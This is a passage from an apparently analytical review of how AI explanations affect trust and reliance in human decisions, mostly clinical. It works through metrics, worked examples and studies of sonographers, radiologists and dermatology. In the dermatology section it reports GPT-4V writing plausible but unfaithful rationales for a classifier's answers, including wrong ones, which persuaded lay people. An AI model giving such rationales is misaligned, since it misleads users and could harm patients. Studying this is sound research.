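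The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Although the highlighting changed how people acted on the AI's advice, the trust they reported barely changed, averaging 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but the effect is modest. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy was 56% with highlighting and 54% without. Participants were right only about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, so few of them knew enough to judge a highlighted word. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer changes the task, because people may stick to that answer.

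*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the reverse pattern in an experiment where 126 people classified images. Explanations shown alongside confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. The confidence scores may account for part of the difference, since a low score gives people a direct reason to doubt the AI. Either way, a single figure for the effect of explanations on reliance would hide two effects that can move in opposite directions.

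### Following more advice or judging it better

Accuracy can rise simply because people accept more advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show this by calculating the accuracy of someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the software is right with probability *p* and the user accepts a share *a* of its advice at random, the expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is 80%, someone who accepts 68% of the advice has an expected accuracy of 60.8%, and someone who accepts 86% has one of 71.6%. The doctor's 72% and 78% are higher, but her advantage over a random accepter falls from 11.2 percentage points to 6.4.

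They also propose a score, Q, for how well a user chooses which advice to accept. It places the user's accuracy between the worst and best possible for the amount of advice accepted. At 68% acceptance, accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, so the doctor's 72% gives a Q of 0.60. At 86% acceptance, the range is 66% to 94%, so her Q falls to 0.43 even though her accuracy rises to 78%.

The method gives discouraging results when applied to published experiments. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right about 67% of the time, but participants followed it in 86% of cases with static explanations and 88% with interactive ones. Q was 0.29 and 0.22 respectively, and participants were less accurate than the AI alone. In an earlier experiment by Schoeffer's group, explanations that highlighted task-relevant features slightly raised acceptance of the AI's advice, and those that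 highlighted gendered features lowered it. Q was 0.53 without explanations and 0.50 and 0.52 respectively with them, so the explanations changed how much advice people accepted without helping them choose which advice to accept.

Small samples can also be misleading. If an AI is right on 7 cases out of 10, someone who accepts 7 of its recommendations at random and rejects the other 3 has an 18% chance of getting more cases right than the AI.

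The usual definition of appropriate reliance can also lead to contradictory conclusions. With explanations, the doctor makes 22 errors, 14 of them by accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like over-reliance, but she would gain 2 points by accepting every recommendation, which suggests that she relies on the software too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments.

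One framework compares the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The reliance level is the probability that the person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own answer. Someone may lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). A doctor who underestimates the software may only need to know its error rate, but one who accepts incorrect flags needs help judging individual scans.

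This approach is also fairer to the doctor. If nothing visible on a scan distinguishes a vein from a bleed, accepting a flag that is usually right is a sensible decision, even if surgery later proves the flag wrong. The usual definition would, in hindsight, call that decision over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues add that an explanation gives their ideal decision-maker no new information, because it derives from the case and the advice, which that decision-maker already uses perfectly. On this view, explanations can help only by making something easier for an imperfect decision-maker to notice. An arrow might well help a doctor who has missed the faint streak it points to, but there is no reason to expect every arrow to help.

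The same trade-off appears when designers try to reduce reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on law-school logic questions and on estimating how many beans were in a jar. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures tended to reduce over-reliance, but people also followed good advice less often. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

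On those questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% had they always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one, so asking how confident they were would not have revealed these mistakes.

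More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of input. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

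### What researchers mean by appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of what the term means, under which the same behaviour can have quite different names. Ten studies took the traditional view and compared the final decision with the advice. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, and assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

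| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

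A doctor who corrects her own mistake because of good advice shows appropriate reliance under one study's definition and a beneficial form of over-reliance under another's. A reader who compares only the abstracts could mistake this difference in terminology for a difference in how people behaved.

The review counts seven studies in which interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Explanations based on examples or on important features mostly had no explicit effect, as did showing the AI's uncertainty. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the advice, did better, and so did second opinions. The count is only a rough guide to what works, because the negative group includes factors such as task difficulty, which are not design interventions.

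Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and about a third simulated the AI. Participants typically judged something like a hotel review or a bird photograph, with a small bonus at stake. They had less of the knowledge needed to catch an error than a radiologist has, and less reason to look for one. The results are fairly good evidence of how laypeople treat advice on unfamiliar tasks but weak evidence about doctors, who might use explanations better or be more reluctant to change their minds.

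### From trust to better decisions

The argument that explanations improve decisions by raising trust depends on three premises: explanations raise reported trust, people who report more trust follow more advice, and following more advice makes decisions better.

The best-known evidence for a link between explanations and trust is a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, which combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found a positive correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The abstract calls this moderate, but it is weak on the paper's own scale, where moderate begins at 0.3. It accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

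The average also combines studies with very different results. I² was 78%, so most of the variation between studies was not due to chance. Based on the paper's estimate of that variation, the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. The correlations for a hotel-review site and a stroke unit may be at opposite ends of this range.

Atf and Lewis's text gives a slightly different correlation from the table (0.194) and a very different test statistic. They say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked statistical indicators, yet 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews, observation and similar methods, and they do not explain how they got correlations from these. They also do not separate experiments that gave explanations to some people and withheld them from others from other studies, so the pooled figure cannot show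 that explanations caused the trust. People may find a system easier to understand when they already like it. Explanations probably do raise trust on average, but too weakly to assume that they will for any particular system. Schemmer's participants reported no more trust with explanations, and Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations can raise or lower trust among clinicians.

The link from trust to reliance is not much stronger. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25. In *Show me the evidence*, the correlation was 0.425 across all participants but negative within each of the three groups the paper lists, at −0.35 in two of them. This can happen when groups with higher average trust agree with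 the AI more, even though the more trusting people within each group agree with it less. The overall correlation is then a poor guide to how one person's reliance changes as they come to trust a system more.

Like the doctor on the night shift, other people rely on systems they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for hallucinations and weak mathematics but used it heavily, partly because asking a human expert was socially harder. Distrust sometimes leads people to check a system's output. One participant in the fact-checking study said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

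If explanations affected reliance only through trust, correlations of about 0.2 and 0.25 would imply, in a simple linear model, a correlation of only about 0.05 between explanations and reliance.

Even if explanations strongly increased trust, and trust strongly increased reliance, whether the added reliance improved decisions would depend on the software. In a yes-or-no task, someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can expect to be more accurate by accepting more of it if the software is right more than half the time, but can at best match the software's accuracy. To do better, she has to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Trust doesn't obviously help with that. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with higher trust accepted more good advice (a higher RAIR) but also gave up more of their own right answers (a lower RSR).

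Higher reported trust does not show that explanations improve decisions, though they may still do so in some cases for other reasons. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations helped people correct their own mistakes without raising trust. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the highlighted words taught participants something about the task. A researcher who wants to know whether this happens with head scans has to measure people's decisions, not just their trust.

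### Trust and adoption

One reply is that a system can't improve anyone's decisions if nobody uses it. Schemmer and colleagues accept that adoption remains important. In the example with first answers, the doctor would be right on 64 of the 100 scans alone, 72 with the software and 78 with its explanations as well. If distrust makes her switch the software off, she will get at least 8 fewer scans right, which matters more to her patients than any refinement in how she weighs the advice. A hospital could use the three-item trust scale, which predicts people's intention to rely on a system, to spot this risk early.

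Probably the best reason to measure trust is that people need some trust in a program before they will open it. That doesn't justify making trust as high as possible. People who intend to use a program may not use it well, and persuasive explanations could get a bad program adopted as easily as a good one. Evidence that the program is accurate on the hospital's own patients would be a safer way to win over a reluctant doctor, because her trust would then be warranted.

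A user's level of trust could also help determine when to show an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesises that showing supporting explanations only when trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This treats low trust as a problem to correct, which is reasonable if the software is usually right and the user is too suspicious of it. But if the doctor distrusts a flag because she has recognised the flagged spot as a vein, a supporting explanation could persuade her to accept the software's mistake.

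When a hospital chooses the software, the flags appear on the doctor's screen whether or not she trusts them. Her trust may still affect whether she opens a flag or clicks past it, but a questionnaire about adoption would not measure this, because she already counts as having adopted the system.

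## Dispositional trust: what the user brings

Two doctors may expect very different things of the same software before they first use it. Researchers usually measure this dispositional trust as the propensity to trust automation, by asking how far people agree with general statements such as "automated systems mostly work well". In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before seeing any of its results. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point propensity scale gave estimates about 8 points higher on average. The difference was still about 7 points after controlling for knowledge of AI and need for cognition.

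Need for cognition is how far a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. The psychologists Cacioppo and Petty wrote about it in 1982, and researchers measure it with a questionnaire. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes the statement "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. The trait isn't about machines, so a doctor who enjoys hard thinking can either trust or distrust software. It might affect how explanations work because a doctor has to think about an explanation to find a mistake in it.

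### The same explanation, two starting points

Suppose a wary doctor scores 2 for propensity and a trusting doctor scores 4. On the figures above, the trusting doctor would expect the software to be about 17 points more accurate, say 77% against 60%. Both see a flag with a convincing heat map, which is twice as likely to appear when the flag is right as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the wary doctor's belief that the flag is right should rise from 60% to 75%, and the trusting doctor's from 77% to 87%. If both call the surgeon whenever they are more than 70% sure, the map changes only the wary doctor's decision.

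Now suppose the map highlights a vein, which is half as likely when the flag is right as when it is wrong. The two doctors' beliefs that the flag is right fall to 43% and 63%, and only the trusting doctor changes her decision. Doctors don't make these calculations in practice, but the example shows how an explanation could reduce under-reliance in one person and over-reliance in another without changing either one's disposition.

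A single session is unlikely to change a user's dispositional trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on people looking for health information. A mechanistic explanation of how the AI works did not significantly change their general trust in AI assistants for this purpose (p = 0.071). The p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a small effect remains possible.

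In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), 40 people used an assistant for public transport passengers in virtual reality, either with or without explanations. People with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the assistant. Explanations also raised reported trust, but they did not significantly raise trust measured from behaviour, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

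Averages like these can hide people who respond in opposite ways. The 128 participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) rated visualisations of how AI models work, with and without an explanation written by a language model. Average trust was 3.76 without the explanation and 4.01 with it, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.39, more than the average gain. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people would trust the visualisations less with an explanation. Trust rose most among those who gave low ratings without one, much like the wary doctor above. However, people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and a low rating for a visualisation doesn't necessarily reflect a wary disposition.

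### What health professionals say they would trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to evaluate 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. The scenarios varied in three outcome features (stated accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five process features (a familiar interface, explainability, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation). Familiarity had the largest effect on trust (beta 0.71), followed by team agreement (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had a small effect (0.10).

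Process features made up 80.3% of the total size of the effects, partly because there were five of them and only three outcome features. If every feature had mattered equally, process features would have made up 62.5%. The average process feature had about 2.4 times the effect of the average outcome feature.

The professionals also differed widely in their baselines, or how much they trusted the systems overall. A baseline is this study's closest measure of dispositional trust, though it also reflects how readily a person gives high ratings. Demographic details predicted baselines poorly, explaining 6% of the variation (R² = 0.06) among people whose ratings were not used to fit the statistical model. Using these details to predict a new doctor's baseline, instead of guessing the average, would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

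Groups can still differ on average. In *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, a survey of Spanish health professionals in late 2024, physicians, younger staff and those familiar with the technology tended to trust medical AI more. But a hospital would often be wrong to assume that a young physician is enthusiastic about it. The general public seems equally hard to predict. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), age, gender, education, income and political party together explained an average of 6% of the variation in people's views on the quality of AI information and on how lapses in that quality would affect their trust in AI and their use of it.

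Having people rate described systems is a good way to compare features. Ríos-Díaz varied the features and had the same people judge many combinations, so the results can show which features raise stated trust. The size of an effect is harder to interpret because it depends on how much the feature differs between descriptions. A doctor may care little whether a program is 90% or 92% accurate but a great deal whether it is 90% or 60% accurate.

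A description also leaves out what makes an explanation useful or harmful. The professionals could read that a system was explainable, but they saw no heat map that might have pointed to a vein. They also had no advice to follow or reject, so the study measured only reported trust, which corresponds only loosely to reliance.

Studies that asked about trust differently have ranked these factors in a different order. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, had 41 health professionals rank reasons for trusting AI, and clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability. Patients may also have different priorities. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reported on a survey of 3,000 US adults in which the AI's performance had the strongest influence on trust. According to NEJM Clinician, participants imagined that an AI had diagnosed their rash, compared two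 versions of the visit and chose the one that inspired more trust. The descriptions gave the AI's performance relative to clinicians, which may mean more to people than an accuracy figure alone. The professionals in Ríos-Díaz's study clearly found explainability attractive, but this is not enough to conclude that doctors barely care about accuracy.

### Ten clinicians, one set of explanations

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age, the age of a pregnancy, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and a real explanation in the third.

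The explanations used prototypes, which in this model were parts of training images. Heat maps showed which regions of the new image matched the prototypes.

The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, while the model alone was off by 9.4 days. Adding explanations reduced the clinicians' error to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant.

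In Nicolson and colleagues' study, explanations barely changed clinicians' reliance on the model or their trust in it. Clinicians' estimates fell within the model's range (usually about two weeks wide) 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them. The weight of advice, which is 0 when a clinician keeps her first estimate and 1 when she moves all the way to the model's, rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The study counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than her own, or did not move towards one that was further away. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. None of these changes was significant.

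However, individual clinicians reacted very differently from one another. With explanations, six became more accurate and four became less accurate, and the changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The table shows four of the clinicians.

| Clinician | Agreement with the model, without → with explanations | Change in average error | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% → 98% | 7.1 days better | "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
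| B | 29% → 37% | 7.1 days better | "on occasions, it was completely off" |
| C | 100% → 100% | 0.4 days worse | Proof of accuracy is "as much explanation as I need" |
| D | 97% → 69% | 4.4 days worse | "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

The explanations increased clinician A's trust in the model and reduced clinician D's. A had been sceptical of the model, although it was much more accurate than most of the group, while D had followed it nearly all the time. Clinician B improved as much as A but still usually disagreed with the model, so following more advice was not the only way to improve.

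Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that might predict who would benefit, including age, clinical experience and prior opinions of AI, and found nothing significant. This is weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because with ten people a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a trait of moderate importance. The explanations also always came in the third stage, so some of the changes may reflect practice or boredom. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head, not by judging its appearance.

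The clinicians' broader comfort with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice did change, falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study. This attitude is narrower than a disposition because it concerns only one use of AI, and it is unclear from the study whether the explanations caused the fall. Still, the fall is a reason not to assume that explanations will make clinicians warmer towards AI.

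### Need for cognition in loan and hiring decisions

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their online experiments and found that people who enjoy thinking did not simply make better use of explanations. In one experiment, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which listed how much each detail of the application had contributed, and others saw a "model-centric" explanation, such as a set of rules. The contrast between the two types is imperfect because the loan task took its rules from Anchors, a method that finds a rule for an individual prediction.

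When the AI was right, both high confidence and local explanations helped people decide correctly. According to the statistical model, at low confidence people decided correctly about 49% of the time with a model-centric explanation and 59% with a local one. At high confidence, the figures were about 73% and 81%.

When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, the link between explanation type and over-reliance depended on the user's need for cognition. Local explanations were associated with less over-reliance than model-centric ones among people who scored low on the trait (11% against 28%), but with more among people who scored high (24% against 17%). Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage less analytical people from copying the AI blindly, while analytical people think harder about the details and convince themselves that the wrong answer is right.

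The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis used only 133 decisions, fewer than one per participant, and the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). The reduction among people with low need for cognition was not significant on its own (p = 0.10). The percentages are also uncertain. The coefficients that Cau and Spano report for the hiring task imply over-reliance of about 62% against 81% in the low group and 80% against 67% in the high group, which is the same direction but at far higher levels than those percentages. Their original analyses of the two experiments had found that need for cognition made no overall difference to accuracy in the loan task and did not reduce over-reliance in the hiring task. Everyone in the reanalysis saw some explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

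### Should explanations fit the person?

If the same explanation helps one doctor and misleads another, it seems sensible to show them different things. Cau and Spano propose emphasising local explanations for people with low need for cognition, and withholding or rewording them for people with high need for cognition when the AI's prediction is uncertain. Nicolson's results also support some kind of tailoring, since the clinicians improved by 1.4 days on average but four of them got worse.

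Giving explanations only to the clinicians they help may have a modest benefit. If only the six clinicians who improved with explanations had received them, the group's average error would have been about 13 days instead of 14.3. Showing the model's estimate had already reduced the error by almost 8 days. The 13-day figure is also optimistic, because it requires knowing the results in advance and counts every chance improvement as real.

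A designer would have to predict who will benefit, and the usual traits are poor predictors. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested such traits and questions the whole approach. It suggests that researchers keep studying these traits partly because the data are easy to collect and earlier papers used them. With only one borderline result from loan and hiring decisions, it would be hard to justify basing a medical display on a personality score.

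Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for explanations that most clinicians use in the same way. None of their participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and several found the comparisons confusing. Some of the variation between participants may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than fixed differences between them. Training, or explanations based on the measurements and landmarks that sonographers already use, might reduce this variation.

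Fitting explanations to a person's job is more promising than fitting them to personality. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The information clinicians needed depended on their role and clinical setting, and they cared more about how to act on an output than about technical detail. A hospital already knows which staff are radiologists and which are emergency doctors, so it can give them different displays without a questionnaire.

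Doctors could also decide for themselves whether to keep the explanations on. In the gestational age study, clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose error had fallen (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). That is encouraging, but Nicolson and colleagues cite a prescribing study by Nagendran and others in which perceived usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced decisions.

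A hospital could test each doctor on old scans with known outcomes, but that would take many scans. If a doctor is right about 78% of the time and reads 100 scans with explanations and 100 different ones without, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance. Testing a few formats across all its doctors would give a much clearer answer, but only about which format works best on average.

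## Situational trust: expertise in medicine

A doctor's diagnostic expertise may predict the effect of an explanation better than her age or personality does, because an explanation can only inform someone who can judge it. If software flags a head scan with an arrow that points to a vein, a radiologist can reject the flag. A newly qualified doctor may notice only that the software has found something specific, and take the arrow as a sign of competence. Hoff and Bashir classify this kind of expertise as a situational factor in their model of trust.

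The radiologist's ability to judge the arrow may still add little to her accuracy. Suppose the software raises 100 flags, each with an arrow, and 80 of the flags are right. The arrow points to a plausible spot for 72 of the right flags and 10 of the wrong ones. A radiologist who accepts only flags with a plausible arrow decides correctly 82 times (72 acceptances and 10 rejections). A novice who accepts every flag with an arrow decides correctly 80 times. The radiologist catches 10 of the software's 20 errors but also rejects 8 right flags, so her accuracy is only 2 percentage points higher than the novice's.

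Expertise can also make an explanation redundant. A radiologist who has already spotted a bleed learns nothing from an arrow pointing to it. The arrow may be most useful to a doctor with enough training to recognise a thin bleed once it is pointed out, but not enough to find it alone.

### What clinicians report

Clinicians mostly say that explanations increase their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and could raise or lower it in two. Two others showed no effect, and one was inconclusive.

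The five positive results are weaker than they sound. One came from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, which found only a correlation between how explainable they perceived AI's results to be and how inclined they were to trust it. In another study, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

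Both mixed results came from Naiseh and colleagues, who studied physicians and pharmacists prescribing cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed the decision. Others misunderstood the explanations or used them to confirm what they already thought. In the later study, 41 practitioners accepted recommendations more readily when an explanation came with them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Expertise alone therefore did not ensure that they used the content of an explanation well.

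A newer review covers more studies but has similar problems. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 assessments that measured it with a dedicated instrument. Seven assessments had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. The median study had only ten clinicians, and about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

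Only six of the studies explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Explanations improved safety in two of the six and worsened it in two. In one of the studies where safety worsened, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases. A hospital that looked only at the 24 increases in trust could easily miss this risk.

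Clinical expertise also differs from skill at reading explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists rated how well they understood six types of AI output, and their ratings often exceeded their actual comprehension. An eye specialist may recognise a diseased retina and still misread the colours on a heat map.

### Adding more explanation

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested whether more explanation builds more trust. In the study, 28 clinicians in breast cancer care, 17 of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time. They worked first alone and then with four versions of an AI system that was 81% accurate. The first version gave only a classification, and the second added a probability for each class. The third also marked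 the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth divided that location into areas of high and low confidence.

The clinicians' trust ratings stayed at about 3 out of 5, with no significant differences between versions. Their accuracy was about 74% with the classification alone and much the same with probabilities, but it fell by 7 points when the system marked the tumour's location. It remained about that low in the fourth version, which the clinicians also found harder to understand and slower to use than the first.

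Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could explain some of the fall. Neither trust nor accuracy differed significantly with years of experience, but 28 people are too few to rule out a difference.

The trust ratings may have measured little beyond agreement. For each image, clinicians rated how much they agreed with the AI's suggestion and how much they trusted it, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.85. A clinician who has just disagreed with a diagnosis is unlikely to rate it highly for trust, whatever she thinks of the system.

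Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, apparently analysed the same 28 clinicians again, this time by how confident the AI was. Compared with showing no confidence score, a score below 90% lowered trust by 0.16 points. A higher score raised it by 0.10, which could be chance (p = 0.169), although the abstract calls the increase substantial.

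According to the abstract, high scores also caused over-reliance and reduced accuracy. The evidence for this is doubtful. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high scores (reported p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low scores (reported p = 0.675). It would be strange for the smaller fall to be significant and the larger one far from significant in the same analysis, so the two p-values may have been swapped. If so, the experiment would show that clinicians did worse when the AI's confidence was low, perhaps because those images were harder.

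### Annotated X-rays

Gaube and colleagues (2023) tested whether specialists and other doctors respond differently to the same explanation, which neither review can show. In this early experiment, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine saw X-rays with and without annotations.

The annotations had little or no effect on trust in either group, or on the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses. But the doctors in internal and emergency medicine were more accurate with annotations (p = 0.042), while the radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12). This fits the idea that pointing to a finding helps doctors who can recognise it but might have missed it.

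This support is fairly weak, however. One p-value just below 0.05 and another somewhat above it do not show that the two groups differed. The paper's title also specifies that the doctors benefited from "correct" advice, and an annotation that draws a doctor's eye to a fracture might draw it just as easily to a harmless shadow.

### Moles and rashes

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both doctors and people with no medical training, and included wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

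In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. This task was much harder because the doctors had to type in a diagnosis instead of choosing between two. The AI was right on about 79% of these cases.

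Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others explained the prediction with a heat map, three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a short written rationale.

An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI that could also analyse images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer and asked it for reasons, which it supplied whether the answer was right or wrong. The rationales could therefore be plausible but not faithful, because GPT-4V had no access to what had led the classifier to its answer.

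### What happened to the lay people

The lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in their accuracy with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
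| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This pattern suggests that explanations may have made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. When the AI was wrong, the written rationale did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

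One of the photographs showed an unusual-looking but harmless mole, which the classifier called a melanoma. The rationale given was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the participants had learned this from a tutorial just before the experiment. They could see that the rationale matched the tutorial and the picture, but they did not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A little training may make someone more receptive to a bad explanation if it teaches them the signs to look for but not the exceptions.

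Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written rationales raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 points more than poor heat maps and 9 points more than poor sets of similar images. This is fairly direct evidence that a written rationale can persuade lay people even when its content is weak.

Xu and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust, but they infer it from changes in accuracy. They asked participants whether they could trust the AI, but used the answers to adjust the statistical analysis rather than as a main result. The experiment therefore shows an effect on reliance, not on reported trust.

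### What happened to the doctors

With AI, the share of cases in which the primary care doctors put the right diagnosis first rose from 11.5% to 33%. The share in which the right diagnosis was among their three answers rose from 16% to about 60%.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. On average, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written rationale, the least helpful display. But the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.268), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with a rationale to 4.4 points better. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 doctors. The experiment gives no reason to think that rationales made these doctors more accurate than the prediction alone did, but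 it does not establish that rationales made them less accurate.

Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that their expertise protected them. This may be partly true, but the doctors started with only 11.5% of their answers right, so their accuracy could not fall much. The lay people started at about 70% on a two-way choice, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further.

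The doctors also resisted a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only 33%. Even if all their correct answers came from cases where the AI was right, they ranked another diagnosis first in more than half of those cases. Many of them listed the AI's suggestion second or third, which is a reasonable hedge. Still, their resilience to errors seems to come partly from a general reluctance to change their first answer, and much of that reluctance would be classed as under-reliance in the table of reliance.

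Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the doctors' cases, to compare levels of expertise on the same task. More students than doctors were "deferential", meaning that all their correct answers came from cases where the AI was also correct. But this measure is unreliable on such a hard task, because a student could count as deferential simply by not knowing enough dermatology. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would get two cases in a row wrong 78% of the time, without following any advice.

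The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group's initial accuracy was 65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest. Part of that gap may exist because the measure classes people who do badly on certain photographs as deferential. Less skilled people may well defer more, but this comparison makes the evidence for that look stronger than it is.

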